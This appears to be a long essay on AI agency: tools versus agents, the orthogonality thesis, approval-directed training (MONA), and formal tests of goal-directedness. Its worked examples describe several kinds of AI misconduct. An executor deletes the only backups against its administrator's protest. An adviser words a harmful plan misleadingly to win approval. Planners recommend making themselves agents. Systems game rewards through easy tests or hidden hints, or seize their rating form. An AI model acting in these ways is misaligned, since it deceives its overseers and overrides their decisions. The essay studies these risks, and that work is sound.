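Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that it is. He was attacking a family of stories about AI in which a superintelligent machine has the goal of making people happy. It puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical that affects pleasure in the brain, or rewires people so that they are happiest sitting in jars. We would doubt the sanity of a person who suggested this, so Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for the same idea. Applied to the executor, his argument has four steps:

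1. An intelligent executor knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. The administrator's protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong this time.
3. If it deletes the backups anyway, it treats its conclusion as infallible.
4. No coherent system can know that it is fallible and act as if it were infallible, so the executor isn't intelligent.

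Loosemore thinks a machine like this would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He also complains that Legg and Hutter replaced the ordinary meaning of intelligence with a technical one, which lets people call the machine intelligent despite the contradiction.

He had made similar remarks before he published the paper, and by 2013 people who worry about AI risk had answered that the machine may know exactly what its makers meant without having that as its goal. This answer challenges the second step. The executor has made no mistake about the disk, the backups or the administrator. It predicted that the restore would fail and that she would object. Its score doesn't match her wishes, but a score isn't a belief, so evidence can't show that it is false.

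Whether the administrator's protest changes the executor's plan depends on the executor's goal. Suppose its goal is to do what she wants, and it treats U only as evidence of that. After her protest, it assigns a 90% probability to the score that includes a 5,000 penalty for destroying an only copy, and 10% to the original score. Deleting the backups is now worth 0.1 × 999 − 0.9 × 4,001, or about −3,501. The slower plan is worth 820 on both scores, so the executor drops the deletion. But if its goal is U itself, it learns only that she is upset, and deleting the backups still scores higher, at 999 against 820. Loosemore's argument works for the first kind of executor but not for the second.

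People also knowingly act against the evolutionary function of their desires. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who know this use contraception, and nobody thinks they're stupid for it. The comparison is imperfect because evolution isn't someone giving orders. But it shows that knowing why a desire evolved doesn't necessarily give people a reason to serve its original function.

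An obvious remedy is to make the executor check with its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, warned that a machine with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with its programmers first would rewire them without asking. That is a fair reply if the rule about asking overrides everything else, as Weld and Etzioni's constraints did. But if the rule is only one term in the score, a plan that violates it can still score highest.

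Developers have to give a machine a goal before it is clever enough to work out what they meant, so waiting for it to become that clever doesn't solve the problem. Even an instruction like "do what I mean" has to be specified precisely at that early stage. Large language models have made this part easier, because they learn a lot about what people mean before developers train them to behave in particular ways. But a model can learn what people mean without learning to act on it, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

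Loosemore proposed a machine without an explicit top-level goal. Many weak constraints would act together to produce its behaviour, so a single badly worded goal couldn't control it. He counted about seven billion people as working examples of this design and found no working examples of the logic-based design. Today's neural networks are closer to his design than to the logical machines he criticised. But people aren't very reassuring examples, because many have harmed others while fully understanding the protests.

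A commenter on the version Loosemore posted online objected that the drip and the jars are only illustrations. Showing that a machine would avoid these particular disasters doesn't show that it would avoid the many others nobody has thought of.

### Can any intelligence go with any goal?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes the distinction between knowing and caring in its orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

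Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also doesn't claim that giving a superintelligent system a particular goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that arguments about AI risk start from this modest claim about what is possible but then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

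The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, knowledge about the backups alone could not make the executor protect them. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate action, a system might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs.

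Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show what this definition leaves out. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he says the man could still be extremely intelligent, since he may be excellent at arranging his life to suit it.

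*General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" and treats "intelligent agent" and "efficient agent" as synonyms. Few people would deny that a machine could be efficient at something horrible. Someone who says that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't delete the backups may therefore agree with Bostrom about every possible machine and disagree only about which ones to call intelligent.

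### One notion of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this ambiguity undermines the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The first premise uses general intelligence, meaning the human kind but more of it, while the second uses instrumental intelligence, which only finds means to a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

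They also tried using the same notion in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them, and a machine that far exceeds people in virtually every area of thought should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. A chess program is already far better than any person at chess, but it has no information about anything outside the board.

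To become dangerous, the chess program would have to consider more than the game itself. It might work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a program that could consider these things couldn't also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

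Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary superintelligent version of the Go program AlphaGo. Under the usual argument, the program could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call this distinction arbitrary. They accept that powerful instrumental AI could cause great damage, and they admit they may have overlooked a better argument.

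Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a thought can be accessible in two ways. A machine may be able only to consider whether the thought is true, or also to conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine can consider any thought that we can, but greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. If it means more suffering, the machine can conclude that killing everyone has negative utility and still have no reason to care.

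Häggström also says that a machine considering a new goal can judge it only by its old one. Suppose the executor considers adopting the penalty of 5,000. It would then choose the slower plan, which scores 820 instead of 999 under its present scoring rule, so it keeps that rule. It would change the rule if somebody threatened to switch it off otherwise, but only because giving in scores higher under the present rule.

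This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, because thinking about the off switch helps the program to win and giving up Go doesn't. But Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. That assumption could be wrong if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold.

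In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that even the view linking moral judgement to motivation gives little reason to expect a superintelligent machine to behave morally. According to a 2020 survey, about 41% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards that view. On its strong version, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Supporters of the view don't deny that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and have no wish to behave morally, but they say that her statements about what she ought to do aren't genuine moral judgements. Likewise, the view allows for a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills people, and implies only that the machine wasn't sincere.

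Müller and Cannon considered whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They thought this possibility would need its own argument, and that the case for AI risk would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The second point seems right, but it doesn't make such a machine any less dangerous.

Another objection is empirical. Peter Railton, who co-wrote *Agency in Humans and AI*, has suggested that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, ruthless superintelligence may be possible but unlikely, because most ways of developing general intelligence would also develop moral sensitivity. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from wanting to act morally.

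Dung's better evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, including one that makes little sense. Game-playing systems have collected points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. This supports orthogonality for narrow skills. Dung leaves open whether equally arbitrary rewards could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

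### What the two-part definition would have to add

A two-part definition can exclude the literal-minded executor only by being strict about how a system evaluates the effects it predicts:

| What holistic evaluation requires | Can the literal-minded executor pass? |
|---|---|
| Predicting the wider effects | Yes, with the forecaster's world model |
| Giving them some weight | Yes, by subtracting one point for the backups |
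| Weighing them as the user would | No |
| Weighing them as the people affected would | No |

Only the last two requirements exclude it, and both make somebody's values part of the meaning of intelligence. The third uses the user's values, which gives odd results when the user has bad intentions. Suppose the administrator wants the backups gone because they contain evidence against the company. An executor that understands this and quietly destroys them would meet the requirement, while one that refused would count as less intelligent.

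The last requirement avoids this result, but the people affected may disagree. A former employee may want the company to delete her old emails while a court wants them kept. If an executor deletes them, it is intelligent by her standard and unintelligent by the court's, although its predictions and search are the same in both cases. If the court drops its request before the deletion, the executor becomes more intelligent without any change to its program. Someone would have to decide whose values count and how to combine them, which is a moral or political question rather than a question about the machine.

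A less demanding option is to require a system to treat its score as fallible evidence of what its user wants. This captures what is right in Loosemore's argument, and no one has to list the correct values in advance. But it makes doing what the user wants part of intelligence. A burglar who plans a perfect break-in for his own benefit has no user, so it is unclear how the requirement could apply to him. If the requirement applies only to machines, it describes how we want them to behave, and "intelligent" no longer means the same thing for people and machines.

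Ordinary language does sometimes work this way, and Binet's "good sense" was also more than skill at finding means. But including values in the definition doesn't make a dangerous machine less likely. If a system that ignores people's interests doesn't count as intelligent, then by definition intelligent machines won't ignore those interests. A machine that can break into other computers and ignores the harm to people would need another label, such as "efficient", and Bostrom could restate his thesis with that word.

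Even with values included, the definition doesn't separate agents from tools, because the adviser and the executor still pass or fail together.

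## Is a tool just an agent that reports its plan instead of carrying it out?

A tool and an agent can share all their planning and differ only in the last step, but this difference protects people only if someone can judge the plan. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared AI might escape human control. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the passage. Each system follows two instructions, where P is a quantity to maximise, such as the score of a route, and D is the data the program already has:

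- Tool: (1) calculate which action A would maximise P, given D; (2) summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause, and which other actions would score well.
- Agent: (1) calculate which action A would maximise P, given D; (2) carry out A.

Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky admits that a utility function could be fitted to what Google Maps does, as to any behaviour, but he sees no single quantity that guides the whole program and so no reason for it to trick the driver. The idea grew out of a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the discussion that followed. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an edited transcript of the call.

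The adviser and the executor from the disk example fit these instructions well, except that the adviser prints its plan without the likely consequences, which Karnofsky also asked for.

Karnofsky claimed that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, and can therefore replace "carry out" with "summarise". IBM's Watson, which gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its best candidates with a score for each instead. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general involves listing and scoring actions before taking any. If so, people could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks, as a tool first. They could then test a utility function by reading the plans it leads to before anything acts on them.

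He allowed for exceptions, such as a computer copy of a human brain. Neural networks are a partial exception too. Nobody writes their scoring as a separate step, which makes it hard to inspect, but the software around a language model can still print a command instead of running it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) answered Karnofsky for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought tool AI sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English, and that the difficulties would return once somebody tried to write the program. He didn't claim that tool AI was impossible.

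The first difficulty is that Karnofsky's sketched program searches all possible actions and keeps the highest-scoring one, which is impossible for any hard problem. Yudkowsky compares this to Rubik's Cube, where it is easy to check what a sequence of moves does, but people needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that beats humans at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code. Its plans would depend on which ideas its search finds easily, as well as on the score. Karnofsky can correctly answer that an imperfect plan is still only a plan, but it leaves more work for whoever reads it.

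Explaining the plan is hard too. If Deep Blue reports that you must move a pawn or lose the game, the full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might also print a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, when no human can verify how the protein folds. If the score includes understandability, the program will choose explanations for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will certainly die soon, and in despair he ends his life. The prediction was correct, and his death got rid of the disease at no cost.

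Karnofsky answered that a fixed procedure with no utility function should explain the plan. In the comments, he described a tool version of AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises expected reward. It would compute the best policy, print it, and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the utility function until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's internal programs predict only its next inputs. He argued that nobody could tell which part of them represents a server or a person, so a fixed procedure would have nothing to translate.

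Karnofsky had picked AIXI only because its definition is exact. He pointed out that ordinary software handles the same problem, since Google Maps doesn't calculate the way people think but still displays a readable route. Yudkowsky thought this comparison was much too easy. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 algorithms, and it would be hard to work out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good displays for this purpose, but neither of them had checked. Today's large neural networks resemble the Netflix entry more than a route planner, which favours Yudkowsky on this point.

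Even a perfectly readable display has to leave things out. Yudkowsky imagines a plan that frees a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. If the program doesn't know that people value music, it may not list the loss as an effect. It could list every file that changes, but the music files would then be mixed in with thousands of temporary files, including the program's own. The adviser has the same problem with the backups. To put the one line that matters at the top of the printout, it would need a fairly good idea of what the administrator cares about. So even a program that can't act needs to share her values, at least well enough to write a useful summary.

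Yudkowsky also disputed that tools are the normal form of software. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input. Programmers include a human in a decision when human advice is worth the delay, which he considered the less common case.

### Does the program model its reader?

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool's summary to be deceptive. Whether he was right depends on a detail that a commenter on his proposal noticed. The program has to predict what would follow from an action, but this could mean either of two questions:

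- What would happen if people carried out this plan?
- What would happen if this program printed this text?

Suppose the adviser uses its original score, which is 999 for deleting the backups and 820 for the slower plan. If it answers the first question, it prints "delete the backups", and the wording doesn't affect the score. The plan is terrible, but the administrator can see that and reject it.

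Under the second question, the adviser's calculation includes her reaction. Suppose she would approve "delete the backups" 10% of the time, the slower plan 95% of the time, and "remove redundant archive copies", which means the same deletion, 90% of the time. A rejected plan scores 0. The expected scores are then 0.1 × 999, or about 100, for the plain wording; 0.95 × 820, or 779, for the slower plan; and 0.9 × 999, or about 899, for the misleading wording. The adviser therefore prints the misleading wording, even though nobody programmed it to deceive her and it still has no power to delete anything.

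Google Maps has no model of how a driver will react to its wording, so it is safe in this respect. A general planner with a good world model could have such a model. Karnofsky's tool therefore needs a restriction that his two instructions don't spell out: the search must leave out the effects of the tool's own output.

This restriction helps, but it doesn't make the plan easy to judge. The administrator sees a plan only after the search has compared many plans by their effects on the world, so the one she sees isn't typical. Suppose 1% of candidate plans contain a harmful shortcut that she would overlook, and that these plans always score higher because the shortcut saves time. A plan picked at random would be harmful 1% of the time. The best of 1,000 independent plans is harmless only if none of them contains a shortcut, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Her review may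 be good enough for random plans and still fail almost every time on plans selected by a search.

The numbers are invented, and real shortcuts don't always score higher. Karnofsky could also say that she will notice the first failed restore, correct the score and run the search again. People improve most software this way, and it works well as long as they can recover from the first failure. Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't got very far in stating precisely what a person's approval adds.

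### When the best plan is to make the adviser an agent

The adviser might also recommend that its user turn it into an agent. Armstrong (2014) argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a planner looking for the best use of its user's resources will find that it is one of those resources, and that it is clever, fast and already available. He thought the best plan for almost any goal would then be to give the planner that goal and let it act.

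The word "want" in his title can mean just that the plan to turn the adviser into an executor scores highest, even if the adviser has no desires. Suppose the administrator asks for a way to keep 100 GB free all year, and a successful plan scores 1,000 minus the minutes of work it takes her. Clearing the disk by hand takes an hour a month, so that plan scores 1,000 − 720 = 280. Giving the adviser permission to delete files every night takes half an hour to set up, so that plan scores 970. The adviser recommends the second plan, and if she follows it, the adviser becomes an executor.

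But if she only wants 100 GB free today, setting up the permissions is a waste of half an hour. The slower plan scores 820 without them and 790 with them. "Almost any goal" is therefore too strong. The argument needs several assumptions:

- The goal takes long enough, or involves enough surprises, for an agent to do better than a single plan.
- The program's world model includes the program itself and what it could do with more access.
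- The plans it considers include changes to its own role.
- The score contains no sufficient penalty for such changes.
- Somebody carries the plan out.

Programmers could try to break any of these. For example, they could exclude plans that mention the adviser, although Armstrong expected that the plan might not mention it openly. The plan could be a complicated scheme that makes the program an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the program constantly and always follow its recommendations.

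One commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a program told to do something finite and then stop has no reason to create an agent that keeps going. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts the program but not the plan. The adviser prints its plan and stops as instructed, but the nightly deletions begin when the administrator follows the plan. Another commenter remarked that people usually automate things by going from question-answerer to tool to agent. A system administrator who has approved the same kind of plan fifty times may well write a script to approve later ones, even if the planner never suggests it.

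### Do agents act better and learn better?

In Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives two reasons why people will prefer agents even if tools are possible. The first is that agents act better. People don't want good directions, they want to be at their destination, and a person who has to approve every step slows everything down. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

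1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose the adviser takes 20 minutes to find a plan and the administrator takes 20 minutes to check it, so h is 0.5. If the search becomes a hundred times faster, the job becomes only 1.98 times faster. However fast the search gets, the job can never be more than twice as fast. A competitor who removes the check doesn't have this limit.

Having a person check a program's decisions can also be worse than having no check. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later the humans mainly picked among moves the programs suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. He accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may keep humans involved for longer in other fields, but he expects the pressure to remove them to continue.

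Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument, in which rival teams race to build agents to gain power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would ignore theories of safe AI too, so the remedy is to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right about the remedy, but he concedes that people will turn tools into agents unless someone stops them.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose their own data and computation. Suppose a server has 1,024 folders sorted by age, and all those older than some unknown date are expendable. The administrator can tell the program whether any particular folder is expendable. A program that chooses which folders to ask about can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it finds the boundary in about 10 questions. One that has to learn from randomly chosen folders may need hundreds to get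 close. Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in any human record.

He adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and it also has other options. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

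But Gwern uses "action" broadly. It covers which part of an input a neural network attends to, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and how its designers' software chooses its structure, as well as how a robot moves its arm. The adviser could make most of these choices without changing any files. Bengio and colleagues also accept some of them, in a separate program that chooses look-ups only to reduce errors. Karnofsky would have the tool print a request for more data and leave the decision to people, who would give it more autonomy once they had seen that its requests were sensible. So the second argument shows that a capable tool needs some freedom over its own computation, but not that it needs the power to delete things, except where the only way to learn is to try.

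Barak, who compared language models to forklifts, agrees that agents are more useful but says that usefulness is not intelligence. In his view, an agent can get its intelligence from a model that has no goals and that everyone else can use too. This doesn't address Gwern's first argument. It was a good reply to the second in 2023, but the growth of reinforcement learning has weakened it.

Google Maps became harder to classify in this debate. Gwern points out that drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, and their phones send data on the new traffic back to Google. He also assumes that Google constantly tests variations to increase use. The software only displays routes, but he calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Both descriptions seem fair, since Karnofsky was describing the program and Gwern was describing the business around it.

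### Bostrom and Drexler

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided possible AI systems into four "castes", which *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, lists as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, so the executor would be a small genie. A sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for commands.

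Bostrom thought that the safety of tools might be an illusion. In passages quoted by Gwern, Bostrom describes software that searches for a solution and also plans how to search. A sufficiently powerful search might produce a plan to acquire more computers or remove people who could interrupt it. If the software acts on that plan while it is still searching, the harm occurs before anyone has an answer to read. Bostrom concluded that in such a case it would be better to build an agent openly, because the programmers could more easily see which criteria determine what it does. This danger requires a search that can affect things outside itself, so it is much greater with a planner that can rent computers over the internet than with one that runs for an hour on an isolated machine.

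Studies of superintelligence had usually treated AI as the mind of a rational agent with a utility function, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to this starting point and proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services instead. One service might predict disk failures, another plan transfers and a third check for data with no other copy, and together they would not have to form a single agent. Gwern reads Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

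Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt this. The economy contains an enormous number of tasks, and they change before anyone can finish writing special software for each, so software that can learn new tasks by itself has a great advantage. General-purpose language models have shown that he was right about generality. But Drexler's main point still holds, because a general model isn't necessarily one agent with one goal, and companies do use the same model for many separate services.

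### Letting people do the looking ahead

Some designs let the machine act but leave the far-sighted judgement to people. Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) proposes one such design, with a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

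In the disk example, the program would predict how the administrator would rate each command, and it would act without waiting for her. It might predict 0.1 for deleting the backup folder and 0.8 for compressing old logs. The program doesn't rank outcomes itself. If compressing logs is a good first step towards something useful three hours later, the program accounts for this only by predicting how she would rate the command if she looked that far ahead.

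Christiano's agent gains nothing by making her raise all her ratings equally, because it compares actions under the same conditions, and an equal increase doesn't change which is rated higher. Suppose action X would make her raise all her later ratings by 0.2, but whatever state she is in, she rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. The agent does Y, whereas a program that maximised the sum of its future ratings would do X. The agent could still tamper with the ratings if it expects to seize the rating form and give the seizure a perfect score. The seizure then has the highest expected rating, and the agent can end up seizing the form because it expected to.

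*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) brings a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes an early step that looks harmless so that it can later collect a reward it hasn't really earned. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives early actions credit for the rewards that follow. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's approval. The overseer can consider an action's long-term consequences when deciding whether to approve it, but the training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions.

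Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on test-driven development, loan applications and small grid worlds. In test-driven development, a programmer writes the tests first and then the code to pass them. Suppose a system does both and gets a reward of 1 if its code passes. Its code passes easy tests every time, but thorough tests only 60% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts that later reward when it evaluates the tests, so easy tests are worth 1 and thorough ones 0.6. The system therefore learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the system is rewarded for the tests only by the overseer's approval, say 0.2 for easy ones and 0.9 for thorough ones. It learns to write thorough tests, and then learns separately to pass them.

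Similarly, a system that first summarizes a loan applicant and later makes a decision could learn to plant a hint in the summary that lets it use information it is supposed to ignore. Approval of the summary gives it no reason to plant the hint, unless the overseer happens to like summaries that contain it.

David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025) that, by default, the training won't encourage a scheme if the overseer doesn't understand how it works. MONA therefore gives the system no reason to take an odd first step when the overseer doesn't see the point of it. This is an improvement on the adviser, whose harmful shortcut gets past the administrator when she doesn't understand the printed plan.

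The same rule also reduces performance, because it discourages good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose that reorganising a database would look pointless today but save 300 GB next month. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover this by trial and error, but MONA won't unless the overseer foresees the benefit. A system that learns only from approval will tend to reject good moves that look bad, a mistake Shannon wanted his chess program to avoid. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. If one command deletes the backups and the overseer approves it because she thinks the folder is empty, MONA trains the system to run that command.

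### Who evaluates the adviser's plan?

The adviser computes the steps, and the administrator is supposed to judge all their effects. In this job, neither meets the two-part definition of intelligence alone, because the adviser can't judge the effects and the administrator may not be able to do the search. Together they can meet it if she has enough time and knowledge and the printout mentions the backups.

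If she can't judge the plan, she can approve it anyway. Gwern observes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it. She could also ask a second program, perhaps the forecaster, to look for harm. This is sensible, but somebody still has to choose which of the predicted effects count as harm, and a search over thousands of plans may find one whose harm the forecaster also misses. Otherwise, she has to reject every plan she can't follow. The adviser then stays a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but she loses the plans she couldn't have thought of or understood, which may be the ones she wanted a cleverer machine for.

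## Can any test tell an agent from a tool?

Formal tests can separate the executor from the script, but their results for the adviser and the forecaster depend on choices the tester must make. The tests build on Dennett's intentional stance, which also underlies Sutton's view that a system has a goal if it is useful to think of it as having one.

Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts behaviour from the system's materials and the laws of physics, which would be hopeless for a program running on billions of transistors. From the design stance, she assumes that the system will work as designed. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. She might say that the executor wants 100 GB free and believes that the old logs will compress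 well, and so expect it to compress them.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through three of Dennett's examples. Physics is the better way to explain a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism and its goal are about equally simple to describe. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the part of AlphaGo that suggests moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The intentional stance can therefore be useful for a system that does no planning.

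### A utility function for any behaviour

Some goal always fits what a system does, so finding one doesn't show that the system is an agent. Suppose the script deletes a folder of videos and then the backups. The script perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to this sequence of deletions and 0 to every other sequence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates this history above all others. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility is 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

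In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against the common argument that an advanced AI system would be coherent and would therefore pursue goals. A coherent system acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Even twitching is coherent in this sense, so coherence alone doesn't imply anything we would normally call pursuing a goal.

An even simpler utility function, which gives every outcome a reward of zero, fits any behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's (2000) work on inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. With zero reward everywhere, all actions are equally good, so the script, the executor and a program that does nothing would all be optimal.

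None of these functions helps predict what a system will do next. A better one for the script would assign a utility of 1 if the script removes the largest remaining file at every step. This function predicts what the script will do on a new disk, but only because it copies the script's code, and reading the code would be easier.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to avoid the problem. A tester can penalise complicated utility functions, or allow only utility functions that depend on certain variables, such as free disk space, and not on the system's own actions.

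### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records what a system does and asks how probable this behaviour would be if the system were an agent, and how probable if it were what they call a device, which simply responds to its inputs. If she considers both equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

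where A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent models and D is its probability under the device models. Suppose she records the executor for an afternoon and finds that A is 2^(−20) and D is 2^(−26). Both numbers are tiny, as they would be for any long and exact sequence of commands, but only their ratio matters. It is 2⁶, so the odds are 64 to 1 that the executor is an agent, which is a probability of about 98.5%.

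In the experiments, the system was a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different devices if they never make mistakes. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path, but sometimes makes a wrong move. The experimenters chose the triangle's path, and the calculation gave these results, converted here into odds:

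| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | Agent that can change goals | About 700 trillion to 1 |
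| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

(The published figures for the wall-following path don't quite agree with each other, so the table gives the lowest odds that they support.)

The clumsy path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct path to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to end up there, even by a detour.

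The result for the path with two targets depends on the observer's assumptions. A device explains this path far better than an agent does if she assumes that agents never change their goals, but far worse if she allows a change of goal. For the random path, a model that gave each of the four moves a probability of 25% at every step would have made better predictions than either the agent models or the device models. The calculation doesn't include such a third option, so the 92% probability of "device" means only that the device models predicted the path less badly than the agent models did.

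Suppose a disk has ten folders of between 25 and 30 GB, so that deleting any four of them frees at least 100 GB. The script deletes the four largest in order of size. Someone who knows only that the goal is 100 GB of free space would give each of the 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible sequences of deletions a probability of 1/5,040. The rule "largest first" predicts the actual sequence with certainty. Even if the rule takes 5 more bits to describe than the goal, which lowers its odds by a factor of 32, the odds are about 158 to 1 that the script is a device.

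The executor and the adviser are both agents by this test, as they are by Sutton's criterion, because they are easier to predict from their goal than from the details of their search.

No goal about the disk predicts the forecaster's forecasts. But the forecaster may well count as an agent if the observer's list of goals includes "make accurate predictions". That goal is short and predicts the forecasts well for anyone who knows the facts, while a mechanical description would have to include the entire world model. In the experiments, the list of goals consisted of four balloons.

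The list of devices could in principle include every possible program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, as in Solomonoff's method. But one of those programs is a planner with a goal built into it. If the planner takes up 500 bits, the device explanation can never be more than about 500 bits worse than the agent explanation, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for their computing time as well. Agents would then have an unfair advantage, because their models include planning without a penalty, so the penalty for the length of their goals would have to be larger. The executor is a program with a planner in it, so the device and agent descriptions of it are both true. The test only compares the penalties on the two descriptions, and the observer has to choose how large those penalties are.

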